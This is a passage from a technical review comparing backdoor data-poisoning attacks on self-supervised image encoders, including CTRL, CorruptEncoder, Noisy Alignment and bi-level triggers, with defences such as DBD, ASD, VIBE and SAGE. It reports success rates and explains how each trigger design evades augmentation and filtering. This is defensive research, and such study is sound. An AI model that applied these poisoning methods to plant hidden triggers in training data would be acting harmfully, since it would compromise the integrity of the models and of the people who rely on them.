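Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether an attacker without labels can still poison one class. The attacker can use an existing encoder to find a group of images with similar features, and these will mostly belong to one class. The researchers compared a clustering method for finding the group with one that looks for images close to each other but far from the rest. Because the attacker cannot name the target class in advance, they treated whichever class attracted the most triggered images as the target.

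| Dataset | Training method | Random images | Group found by clustering | Group found by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 14.9% | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 9.0% | 44.0% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 6.1% | 47.9% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Barlow Twins | 12.2% | 19.7% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 1.2% | 40.3% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% |
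| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Barlow Twins | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% |

Barlow Twins is another method that matches two views of an image. On CIFAR-10, 87% of the images in the clustered group and 90% of those in the similarity group belonged to one class. On ImageNet-100, the shares were 94% and nearly 100%. Some clustering runs produced groups hardly purer than a random sample.

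Much of the improvement in the last column's ImageNet-100 results comes from the class itself rather than from the purer groups. When the researchers ran the attack with SimCLR using true labels to pick images from the same two classes, success was 53.5% for the class that clustering had found and 75.0% for the other. These attacks also altered a lot of data. Their rates, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on ImageNet-100, are each equivalent to 60% of a class.

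When a faint Hello Kitty picture replaced the patch, even random selection reached 26.6% on CIFAR-10, while the two selected groups reached 71.3% and 73.8%. This is consistent with Huang's frozen-encoder test, where Blended was the most persistent attack. But the Hello Kitty picture was twice as strong as Huang's, and may have shifted images towards some class even without poisoning.

### What DBD's authors left out

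Huang's group excluded attacks on self-supervised learning on the grounds that they require control over more than the training data. BadEncoder does, because it alters a trained encoder's weights, but Saha's patch attack needs only poisoned training data. Sun and colleagues draw the same distinction and consider attacks that only poison data more realistic. Huang's group assumes the attacker can change the training data at will, so Saha's attack and CTRL are both among the attacks DBD is meant to handle.

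In their follow-up study, Li and colleagues examined DBD, which they call BDD. They considered its first two stages the same as their own set-up, so they looked only at the filter. The classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean images of the target class, and its confidence varied less on the poisoned ones. They concluded that no threshold would separate the two well.

This is good evidence that the filter fails against such an attack, but it does not include the attack success rate against the full defence. DBD's third stage also retrains the encoder, which could in principle weaken a backdoor that the filter missed.

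There is reason to doubt that the full pipeline would defend against CTRL. Under BadNets, the dataset contains frogs stamped with the trigger, and the third stage can teach the network that they are frogs. If an attacker alters only cats, the dataset contains no frogs with the trigger, so nothing in the training data contradicts the link between trigger and cat. This argument is untested. Running the full pipeline against CTRL would be a fairly small experiment, and its result would matter more than most of the indirect evidence on either side.

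### Triggers that resemble augmentations

Li's high success rates for CTRL depend on the defender training without blur. Sun and colleagues took their default augmentations, which do not include blur, from Li's study. When they added Gaussian blur on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, which is chance. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, found a similar drop on CIFAR-10. Across four training methods, CTRL succeeded 40.1% to 81.1% of the time without blur and 11.2% to 22.0% with it.

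Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which wipes out a fine repeating pattern, even one that covers the whole picture. A trigger that survives cropping can therefore still fail. The finding may also explain part of the variation between laboratories' results, such as the rate of about 10% that Dai's group got with MoCo v2, which usually includes blur among its augmentations. It also weakens the case against DBD, because Huang's SimCLR training used blur too, so CTRL's 85.3% is probably a poor guide to what it would achieve there.

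*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests several faint triggers that work well on supervised classifiers, including the WaNet warp and two Instagram-style colour filters, by trying to plant them with BadEncoder's method. Averaged over six pairs of datasets, the attack succeeded 10.9% of the time with WaNet and 25.9% and 21.5% with the two filters.

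Their explanation is that these triggers look to the encoder like ordinary augmentations. Suppose an encoder $F$ has learned its task perfectly, so that any two augmented versions of a picture $x$ get identical features. If the trigger $I$ is itself one of the augmentations, then

$$F(I(x)) = F(A(x)) \quad \text{for every augmentation } A,$$

and no classifier that sees only the features can treat the triggered picture differently. A colour shift that turns frogs into cats would have to do so for every frog whose colours the training program had happened to shift.

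The theorem nearly restates its assumption. Real encoders are never perfect, and real triggers are rarely exact copies of an augmentation. WaNet fits the theorem poorly because its trigger warps pictures, and SimCLR's augmentations include cropping and resizing but not warping. Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders learn to ignore small changes similar to those they trained on. In support, they report that a SimCLR-trained network had trouble telling warped pictures from augmented ones. This agrees with Huang's WaNet result and suggests that the defence does more than remove the link that labels create between the trigger and the target class.

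To avoid the overlap, the researchers trained a small network to produce triggers whose colours differ from those of augmented pictures, with a penalty for changes a person might notice. This attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on average. However, the attacker also adjusts the encoder directly and knows which augmentations it was trained with. The result shows that an encoder can contain a backdoor with a faint trigger, but not whether poisoned pictures alone could put one there.

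### Fitting the trigger to the training

Sun's group used only data poisoning and designed a trigger by simulating the defender's training. Their method, bi-level trigger optimisation, alternates between training a stand-in encoder on poisoned data without labels and adjusting the trigger so that triggered pictures stay close to the target class in that encoder's features despite the augmentations.

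This avoids the main weaknesses of Huang's adaptive attack on DBD, partly because it restarts the stand-in encoder regularly instead of fitting the trigger to a single encoder.

With 1% poisoning, and no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, Sun and colleagues report the following success rates.

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 94.8% | 84.6% |
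| CIFAR-100 | 90.4% | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 96.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |

The trigger was always fitted using SimSiam as the surrogate model, but it also worked against other training methods. It transferred to seven other network architectures too, with attack success rates from 86.8% to 93.4%. Adding blur defeated CTRL, but this trigger still had a 99.1% success rate on ImageNet-100. Sun's group tested seven defences, but not DBD.

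These numbers may reflect more than the effect of poisoning. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of trigger to encoders trained on clean data, and it succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on CIFAR-10. Subtracting that clean-data rate leaves 9 to 18 percentage points for the poisoning. On ImageNet-100 the remainder was larger, at 23 to 47 points. Sun's group reports about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with Chen's result unless the two groups measured different things.

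The triggers partly support Chen's reading. Sun's group noticed tentacle-like patterns in the trigger for the target class "nautilus". A pattern that makes any picture look like a nautilus to any encoder is an adversarial perturbation, and an attacker could use it even on a model trained on unpoisoned data. We shouldn't expect any change to how encoders are trained on poisoned data to remove that part of the effect, and it is weak evidence about whether training without labels weakens backdoors.

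### Attacks that use the crop

Zhang and colleagues proposed CorruptEncoder, an attack that relies on cropping, which had been an obstacle to earlier attacks. Each poisoned picture contains an object from the target class and, elsewhere, the trigger on an unrelated background. If one crop contains the object and the other the trigger, the encoder can match the two views only by giving the object and the trigger similar features.

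The attacker needed only three pictures from the target class. With 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of a 100-class ImageNet subset, the attack succeeded 72.1% to 96.2% of the time on four classification tasks. In the same tests, Saha's patch succeeded at most 14.3% of the time and CTRL at most 35.4%. An attacker therefore doesn't always need a large share of the target class, provided each poisoned picture is designed for the attack.

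Noisy Alignment, the attack that Chen's group proposed in 2025, starts from a further difficulty. A panda with a trigger still looks like a panda, and those features can outweigh the trigger. Let $u$ be the features of a target-class picture, scaled to length 1, and $v$ the features of the triggered panda. Split $v$ into a part along $u$, of length $\alpha$, and a perpendicular remainder $v_\perp$. Their cosine similarity is

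$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp\rVert^2}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to 0.3 raises the similarity to 0.89, even though the panda looks no more like the target. An effective attack should therefore teach the encoder to ignore the rest of the picture when the trigger is present. To do this, the attack uses composite images in which the trigger sits on pictures of other things, beside a picture of the target class.

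They also reran the older attacks under the same conditions. The table gives success rates on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images.

| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha's patch | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder, improved version | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Bi-level trigger | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
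| Bi-level trigger, minus the clean-encoder rate | 34.0% | 47.1% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Noisy Alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

Noisy Alignment does best overall, though it barely beats the plain patch with BYOL. It passed 50% with as little as 0.2% of the data poisoned. The other rows show why it is risky to compare figures between papers. Saha's average for MoCo v2 was 9%, but the same attack reaches 50.9% here, with longer training among other changes. CorruptEncoder does much worse here than in its original paper.

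DBD's first stage may be too short. It stops after 100 epochs to save time, but Chen and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's attack success rate reached 60% to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs, then often declined. They suspect that further training weakens the link between trigger and target by spreading features more evenly. The peak could come earlier or later on a different dataset, but a longer first stage might be safer as well as more accurate.

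### Augmentation as a defence

Since the composite attacks depend on cropping, a defender can stop them by cropping differently. Zhang and colleagues tried several changes against CorruptEncoder.

| Augmentation during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Random cropping only | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Everything except random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
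| Second crop taken close to the first | 56.3% | 0.9% |

Removing random cropping stops the attack but halves the accuracy. Taking both crops from nearly the same place also stops it, because the two views then tend to both contain the object, both contain the trigger, or contain neither. This lowers accuracy by only about 5 points. Chen's group found a similar trade-off for Noisy Alignment. When every crop had to cover at least 80% of the image, the attack's success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5% and accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

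Neither change works against every trigger, and the defender has to choose augmentations before knowing which trigger was used. Taking both crops from the same place defeats CorruptEncoder but could strengthen Saha's simpler attack. That attack needs the patch in both views, and two crops from the same place would both include it more often than two independent crops. Strong blur defeats CTRL but does little to a large coloured patch.

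Augmentation also works as a defence when training uses labels. Borgnia and colleagues reported in 2021 that mixing training images together, or pasting part of one into another, weakened backdoors in ordinary supervised training. This complicates the case for DBD, because Huang's group did not separate the effect of augmentation from the effect of removing the labels.

Chen's group provides one comparison with and without labels on the same poisoned data. They put Saha's patches on half of the target class and trained a supervised network as well as the four contrastive ones. On ImageNet-100, the supervised network had a success rate of 24.8%, lower than all four contrastive methods. On CIFAR-10 it had 80.9%, higher than all four, which ranged from 40.1% to 69.2%. (The paper gives the CIFAR-10 poisoning rate as 0.5%, but its 2,500 images are 5% of the dataset.)

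For label-preserving poisoning, discarding the labels helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. Against label-changing poisoning, some of DBD's protection must come from discarding the labels, because only the false labels link the trigger to the target class. It remains unclear how much protection strong augmentation would have provided by itself.

### Newer encoders

Most of these experiments use SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL or SimSiam with small ResNets. Wang and colleagues also tested two later methods, DINO and MoCo v3, on ImageNet-100. DINO trains a network to reproduce the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on a different view of the same image. MoCo v3 adapts MoCo to vision transformers, a newer design than ResNets. When the poisoned images were chosen by similarity, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time against DINO and 69.8% against MoCo v3. Both methods still match views, so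 one would expect them to share the earlier methods' weakness.

Masked autoencoders, which do not match views, are the more interesting case, but Saha's 2% success rate against one was measured after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues list masked autoencoders as something for future work to check. Building DBD on one would show whether the defence works without view matching, and might avoid the attacks that exploit it.

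### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing attacks are enough to test what protects the encoder. For each trigger, a researcher could make two poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with the same number of triggered images, one with them all in a single class and correctly labeled, the other with them spread across the other nine classes and falsely labeled. On each version, they would train four encoders, with and without labels, using either light or SimCLR-strength augmentation. Three triggers would cover the main cases: a corner patch that cropping removes, CTRL's pattern that blurring removes, and a blended picture that survives both. Each of the 24 resulting encoders would be tested with two classifiers, one trained on clean labels and one on the dataset's own labels. Encoders trained on unpoisoned data would supply the baseline that Chen's group found missing. Repeating the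 experiment with several target classes and random seeds would show how much the attack success rates vary by chance.

If the lack of labels is the main reason encoders resist poisoning, those trained without labels should resist false labels even under light augmentation, while the supervised ones should fail under both light augmentation and SimCLR's. If augmentation is the main reason, the supervised encoders should resist the corner patch once they are trained with SimCLR's crops and blur. Training on the single-class datasets would show whether discarding correct labels makes the encoder more or less vulnerable, and running the full DBD pipeline on them would measure the success rate that Li's test left out.

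## Whether the backdoor returns when labels are used again

After training an encoder without labels, a defender must still train a classifier with the poisoned dataset's labels, which can bring the backdoor back. Even if the encoder stays frozen, the classifier can learn to link any trace of the trigger in the features to the target class. If the defender trains the encoder further with labels, as DBD does in its last stage, the encoder can learn the trigger from any poisoned images that still carry the attacker's label.

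### Training only the classifier

When Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on a frozen SimCLR encoder, little of the backdoor returned. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, ran a similar test with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned instead of 5%. They also tested an encoder trained with supervised contrastive learning, whose loss treats all images with the same label as positives for one another. They trained a classifier on each encoder using all of the dataset's labels. The table gives the attack success rates.

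| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Encoder trained without labels | Encoder trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | changed | 2.60% | 99.91% |
| Trojan | patch | changed | 5.24% | 99.98% |
| Blended | Hello Kitty over the whole image | changed | 99.99% | 100% |
| SIG | faint pattern over the whole image | kept | 99.02% | 99.93% |
| Label-consistent | patch on perturbed images | kept | 10.76% | 98.87% |

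The patch results partly separate the effect of missing labels from that of strong augmentation, which Huang's experiments did not do. Both of Chen's encoders learned by comparing randomly altered views of images, but only the one trained without labels resisted patches. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, by Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), provides similar evidence from ordinary supervised networks trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. BadNets still succeeded 99.9% of the time, although the label-consistent attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time. For label-changing attacks with a patch, most of the protection therefore seems to come from discarding the labels. These results are less encouraging about augmentation than Borgnia's earlier results with supervised training.

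Discarding the labels did almost nothing against the triggers that cover the whole image. The features evidently kept a trace of the cartoon, which the classifier used. Huang's much lower figure for Blended, 12.19%, may be due to the lower poisoning rate or a weaker blend. SIG is a severe test here because poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 without changing labels requires altering every training image of the target class.

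A trace of the trigger in the features is harmless until something links it to a class. Chen's group trained another classifier on a SimCLR encoder, using only the labels of images they had judged clean and adding a small penalty for assigning the target label to images they had judged poisoned. The attack success rate was 0.00% for both Blended and SIG. This is partly because the penalty trains the classifier to avoid the target class when the trigger appears. But the result suggests that a defender can use an encoder that still represents the trigger if the labels are clean enough.

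### Thirty images that slip through

One way to clean the labels is to remove suspicious images before training the classifier. To find these images, Wang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, then check whether each image's label agrees with those of similar images. They measure similarity on the output of the projection head. This may help because, in a test by the SimCLR researchers, that output retained much less information about added noise than the encoder's features did.

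The nearest-neighbour version of the filter finds the 2,500 images closest to a given image, a number equal to half the size of a CIFAR-10 class. It rejects the image if the most common label among them differs from the image's own label. Smaller neighbourhoods made the filter less accurate.

The other version gives each image an energy score for every class:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_m/\tau}}, \qquad S_c(i) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k} p_{ik}\Big)$$

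Here $z_i$ is the output for image $i$, $\tau$ is the temperature, and the sum in the score covers the $n_c$ images labelled $c$, excluding $i$. The first fraction has the same form as the one in SimCLR's loss, so $p_{ik}$ can be read as the probability of picking image $k$ as the partner of image $i$. The score is the logarithm of the average of these probabilities. The program rejects the image if another class scores higher than its label. Suppose the exponential in the numerator averages 4.0 over images labelled "frog" and 1.5 over images labelled "cat". The denominator is the same for both, so "frog" scores higher by log(4.0/1.5), about 0.98, and the program would reject a stamped frog labelled "cat".

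Wang's group poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a patch and tested the nearest-neighbour filter. The filter removed almost 97% of the poisoned images and about 11% of the clean ones. When they then trained a network from scratch on the remaining images and their labels, the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time.

The filter had removed 97% of the poisoned images but missed about 32. All of these carried the target label, and no other image left in the dataset had the patch, so the patch still predicted the label perfectly. Wang's group cite 50 poisoned images as enough for an attack success rate above 90% on CIFAR-10.

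### Relabelling

The defence puts some of the rejected images back into the training data with new labels. It relabels a rejected image if the filter assigns the image to another class with high enough confidence. In the nearest-neighbour version, confidence is the share of neighbours with the most common label. The threshold is the 80th percentile of confidence among the accepted images, so the defender does not need to guess how many images the attacker altered.

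| Version | Clean images kept | Poisoned images kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 94.19% | 98.4% |
| SimCLR and filtering | 88.95% | 3.2% | 91.94% | 68.9% |
| SimCLR and relabelling | 100% | 100% | 94.06% | 79.8% |
| SimCLR, filtering and relabelling | 88.95% | 3.2% | 92.37% | 4.2% |
| Autoencoder, filtering and relabelling | 22.31% | 5.3% | 51.15% | 3.7% |

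Filtering and relabelling work only together. Relabelling alone leaves every uncertain image with its original label, and enough poisoned images are among them to preserve the backdoor. With both steps, the new training set contains a few stamped frog images labelled "cat" and many more labelled "frog".

The earlier linear classifier example shows why this helps. To fit a stamped frog labelled "cat", the square had to add at least 6 points in favour of "cat". To fit a similar stamped frog relabelled "frog", the square must add nothing. No linear classifier can fit both, and training will usually favour the larger group.

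This also helps explain why DBD worked for Huang's group even though 6 to 38 poisoned images kept their labels, roughly as many as in Wang's experiment. DBD's model predicts "frog" for most of the stamped frogs whose labels were removed, which has much the same effect as relabelling them. Neither method benefits in this way if only cats carry the trigger, because their labels are already correct.

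The last row of the table shows a control experiment in which an autoencoder replaced SimCLR. An autoencoder also learns without labels, by compressing an image and reconstructing it. The filter still removed about 95% of the poisoned images, but it also removed 78% of the clean ones, and accuracy fell to 51%. Learning without labels is therefore not enough by itself. To keep the clean images, the filter also needs features that group images by class, which SimCLR provides.

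The complete method reduced the success rates of four label-changing attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 1.3% and 4.9%. Two of the triggers were small patches, one was a warp and one was the faint chessboard pattern.

Wang's group also tested an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker trains a separate SimCLR encoder and designs a patch that moves stamped images towards the average features of the target class. This is a better strategy than Huang's adaptive attack, which moved poisoned images away from every class. The results depended on the patch's size.

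| Patch in pixels | No defence | Nearest neighbours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 96.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 7 × 7 | 100% | 11.8% | 32.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 99.9% | 33.4% | 37.9% |

The researchers call their method robust to these attacks, but a success rate above 30% is a serious weakness. The largest patch covers 12% of the image, so a person would probably notice it. But the attacker fitted the patch to only one encoder, and a trigger that worked across several might do better.

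### When DBD collapses

With 1,000 poisoned images, DBD did slightly better than Wang and colleagues' method, keeping the attack's success rate between 0.7% and 1.5%. But when Wang and colleagues added more images with the chessboard pattern, the attack's success rate against DBD rose to nearly 100% and DBD's accuracy fell. Their method still worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned.

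They think the likely cause is that DBD filters repeatedly, using the model it is training. If some poisoned images pass the filter, the model starts to learn the trigger. Those images then have a lower loss, so more of them pass the next time. Wang's method filters once, using an encoder trained without labels, so an early mistake cannot grow.

Huang's group, however, reported that DBD still worked with 20% of the dataset poisoned, and their loss chart for that rate used BadNets. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on the trigger. Random crops often remove BadNets' small patch, so few stamped images pass the first filter, leaving few errors to compound. But the chessboard pattern appears in every crop. Wang's comparison doesn't prove that repetition is the cause, because the two defences also differ in how they filter and how they use the rejected images.

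Other groups' tests of DBD show a similar split. The table gives attack success rates.

| Tested by | Dataset | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.96% | 1.73% |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet, 30 classes | 5% | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% (small patch) |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
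| Gao and colleagues | traffic signs, 43 classes | 5% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | ImageNet, 30 classes | 5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Gao and colleagues | faces, 30 people | 5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.76% | 5.12% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these rates are either below 2% or close to 100%. A process that amplifies its own early errors would produce this pattern and make the outcome sensitive to small differences between runs. On ImageNet, for instance, Huang's and Gao's groups both blended in random noise at 10% strength and poisoned 5% of the images, but one group reports a success rate of 0.16% and the other reports 100%.

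Chen's BadNets results are harder to reconcile with the rest. At the same poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Zhu's group found an attack success rate of 1.76%, and Huang's group reported that the defence worked at twice that poisoning rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the symmetric cross-entropy loss failed to separate the poisoned images. But in their experiment with an ordinary classifier on a SimCLR encoder, the attack success rate was only 2.60%, so DBD's later stages would have had to restore the backdoor almost entirely. Their figures for DBD, 92.75% accuracy and 100% attack success, are similar to those in Huang's ablation when the encoder was trained with labels. A difference in how they trained the encoder could explain the result, though this is only a guess. Baoyuan Wu is an author of both Chen's and Huang's papers, so this is not an independent test, and Chen's paper also proposes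 a competing defence.

Retest results for DBD differ even without an attack. On clean CIFAR-10, Wang's group measured 92.05% accuracy for DBD, while Zhu's group measured 70.10%, so any single published figure for DBD is weak evidence. In the larger comparison in *BackdoorBench*, the attack success rate against DBD usually rose with the poisoning rate. This supports the view that the method has a real weakness, even if individual results exaggerate it.

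### Splitting images by how quickly a network learns them

Gao and colleagues argue that DBD can introduce the backdoor before filtering begins, when it trains a classifier on every label, including the false ones. Huang's frozen-encoder results suggest that this risk is small for BadNets, but Chen's results for Blended show that it can be large.

Gao's main example is the input-aware attack, in which a trained network generates the trigger for each image. It succeeded against DBD 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, 2.5% on the faces and 0% on the ImageNet subset. For CIFAR-10, the paper gives a peak rate of 9.2% for poisoned images in the set that kept its labels. That means 230 images if the rate is a share of the 2,500 poisoned images, or 2,300 if it is a share of the 25,000 labelled images, in which case nearly all the poisoned images passed the filter. Both numbers are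 far above the 32 poisoned images that preserved the backdoor in Wang's experiment.

Their alternative, ASD (adaptively splitting dataset-based defence), starts with ten clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. Unlike DBD and Wang's method, it therefore needs a clean labelled subset, though a very small one. Its standard version also has no self-supervised stage. It first trains with MixMatch on the clean images with their labels and on the whole poisoned dataset without labels. Every five epochs, it restores the labels of ten more images per class, choosing those with the lowest loss. After 60 epochs, it keeps the labels of the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss, much as DBD does.

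Loss alone cannot separate all the images, because an unusual but correctly labelled cat can have as high a loss as a stamped frog labelled "cat". From epoch 90, ASD therefore makes a temporary copy of the model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with its labels. It then measures how far each image's loss has fallen:

$$\Delta(x) = \ell(f_\theta(x), y) - \ell(f_{\theta'}(x), y)$$

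Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $f_{\theta'}$ is the copy after the extra epoch, $y$ is the label in the dataset and $\ell$ is the symmetric cross-entropy loss. The copy learns the square almost at once, so the losses of the stamped images fall to nearly zero, while the unusual cat remains difficult. If a stamped image and the cat both start with a loss of 4 and end at 0.1 and 3.5, their losses fall by 3.9 and 0.5. Because the backdoor returns so easily, large falls help identify the images that cause it, so ASD keeps the labels of the half with the smallest falls and then deletes the copy.

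On CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and the ImageNet subset, ASD kept attack success rates at or below 1.7% for all six attacks. DBD failed completely in 4 of these 18 tests and allowed a 9.8% success rate in another, but was otherwise about as effective. On CIFAR-10, DBD had slightly lower success rates than ASD against four of the five attacks it stopped, but ASD had higher accuracy, averaging 93.3% across all six attacks compared with 91.5% for DBD. Without the final split, which recovers the difficult clean images, ASD's accuracy stayed near 80%.

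ASD also has a feedback problem. When Gao's group restored labels too quickly at the start, many poisoned images entered the labelled set and the defence failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. Attack success rates stayed below 5% when the starting images included up to three poisoned ones. With four, Blended succeeded 99.9% of the time and the label-consistent attack 98.9%, although the defence still worked against BadNets and WaNet.

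The group also tested a version for defenders with no clean CIFAR-10 images. It starts from 100 labelled ImageNet images, trains on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, and then trains a classifier on the whole poisoned dataset for one epoch. That epoch is a short form of the step that Gao's group criticise in DBD. After it, the model was only about 52% accurate, with attack success rates of about 9% to 10%, but the later stages raised accuracy above 92% and cut success rates to between 2.4% and 3.5%. A defence can therefore recover from one epoch of training on false labels if its later filtering is good enough.

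### Sensitivity to transformations

Chen and colleagues also let a network learn the backdoor in order to find the images responsible. They train an ordinary network on the poisoned dataset for a few epochs, then rotate and distort each image and measure how far its features move:

$$\Delta_{\text{trans}}(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(\tau(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $f$ is the network's encoder and $\tau$ is the transformation. The network relies on the square to classify a stamped frog image as a cat. If rotation spoils the square, the image's features move back towards those of frogs. A clean frog image looks like a frog before and after rotation, so its features move less.

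The method treats the 20% of images that move least as clean and the 5% that move most as poisoned, and leaves the rest undecided. It then trains a new encoder by contrastive learning, using labels only for the images it considers clean, and trains the classifier with the penalty described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate over seven attacks was 1.21%, with 91.66% accuracy. The label-consistent attack had the highest success rate, at 6.40%.

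Once a defender can reliably identify the poisoned images, training the encoder without labels adds little protection against label-changing attacks, but it made a large difference against two label-preserving ones, SIG and the label-consistent attack. Chen's group used the same filtered labels and penalty with an encoder trained on all the labels, including the false ones. Label-changing attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time, but SIG reached 99.77% and the label-consistent attack 98.34%. With a SimCLR encoder, which is trained without labels, those two rates were 0.00% and 4.88%.

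*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) proposes a filter that seems to rest on the opposite observation. The paper reports that, for the BadNets and Blended attacks, a backdoored model's response to most poisoned images stays stable under adversarial perturbations. Both findings can be true, because a small change to the pixels may leave the trigger recognisable, while a rotation moves it or changes its shape. The filter also needs no additional clean data, but the defender must first train a backdoored model and make it unlearn some of the clean images.

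### Modelling features and true labels

The methods from Gao's and Chen's groups find poisoned images by training a network on the suspect labels. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, stay closer to Wang's approach. They train SimCLR on the poisoned images, then fit a separate generative model to the features of each labelled class. Each model estimates how likely an image's features are within its class.

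Their method, GSSD, uses two tests. A stamped frog labelled "cat" should have a high likelihood under the frog model and a low likelihood under the cat model. An image that a strong perturbation has pushed away from all natural images should have a low likelihood under every model. GSSD uses these tests to identify the target class and remove suspicious images, then trains a classifier on the rest. Next, it relabels poisoned images using the class models and trains on them too, so that the trigger becomes a harmless variation in the data. The researchers report that this greatly reduces attack success while keeping accuracy on clean images.

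In their map of the SimCLR features, the label-consistent images fall outside the ordinary classes. This supports one of the two explanations for DBD's success against that attack, that the perturbations keep the encoder from representing the cats as ordinary cats. The map uses UMAP, another method for flattening features into two dimensions, so some of the doubts about Huang's t-SNE maps also apply to it.

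Both tests assume that poisoned images lie away from the clean images of the target class. CTRL violates this assumption, since Li measured its triggered images and found them among ordinary images of the target class. The cat model would give a cat picture with CTRL's pattern a high likelihood, so the picture would pass both tests.

Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, avoid sorting images into clean and poisoned. They argue that rules for doing so fail against some attacks, including the rules in DBD and in Wang's method. Their defence, VIBE, treats each image's true class $l$ as unknown and the label $y$ in the dataset as evidence about it:

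$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{l} p(y \mid l, x)\, p(l \mid x)$$

The first factor describes how true classes turn into the labels in the dataset, including any changes the attacker made. The second is the classifier that the defender wants. In the running CIFAR-10 example, about 5.6% of frogs carry the label "cat". Suppose the classifier assigns a stamped frog a probability of 0.98 for "frog" and 0.02 for "cat", and every real cat has the right label. Given the label "cat", the relative weights are 0.98 × 0.056 ≈ 0.055 for "frog" and 0.02 for "cat". The image therefore still has about a 73% probability of being a frog, and the model can account for its label without treating the square as a feature of cats.

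VIBE starts from an encoder trained on the poisoned images without labels, then alternates between estimating the true classes and training the network on those estimates. The estimation step also constrains how many images each class receives. Because the encoder keeps changing, a poor start could still lead to a poor solution. The researchers found that self-supervised training beforehand improved both the speed and the result. On CIFAR-10, VIBE's reported attack success rate is more than 12 percentage points below that of the best competing defence. The researchers also tested VIBE on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images.

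The calculation helps only if the original encoder recognises the stamped frog as a frog. For label-preserving attacks, VIBE adds a step that groups similar images and removes the most distant group if it is far enough from the others. This step targets perturbed images like those in the label-consistent attack. Sabolić and colleagues tested eight attacks, none designed to link a trigger to a class during contrastive learning. They acknowledge such attacks but say they usually succeed less often than attacks on supervised training. They recommend more robust pre-training as additional protection.

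### Starting from verified examples

Relabelling cannot correct an image whose label is already right, so a defence against label-preserving attacks needs other evidence of tampering. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of images that an expert has checked and marked as clean or poisoned. The method therefore requires verified data. It also does not use self-supervised learning, since its encoder learns from CIFAR-100 with labels.

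To judge a new image, SAGE takes a weighted vote among the verified ones:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau\, \text{sim}(z, z_j))\, g_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau\, \text{sim}(z, z_j))}$$

Here $z$ is the image's feature vector, $z_j$ is that of verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. Larger values of $\tau$ give close matches more weight. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 and an image has similarity 0.9 with one poisoned example and similarities 0.5 and 0.4 with two clean ones. The weights are about 90, 12 and 7, so the vote for "poisoned" is 82%.

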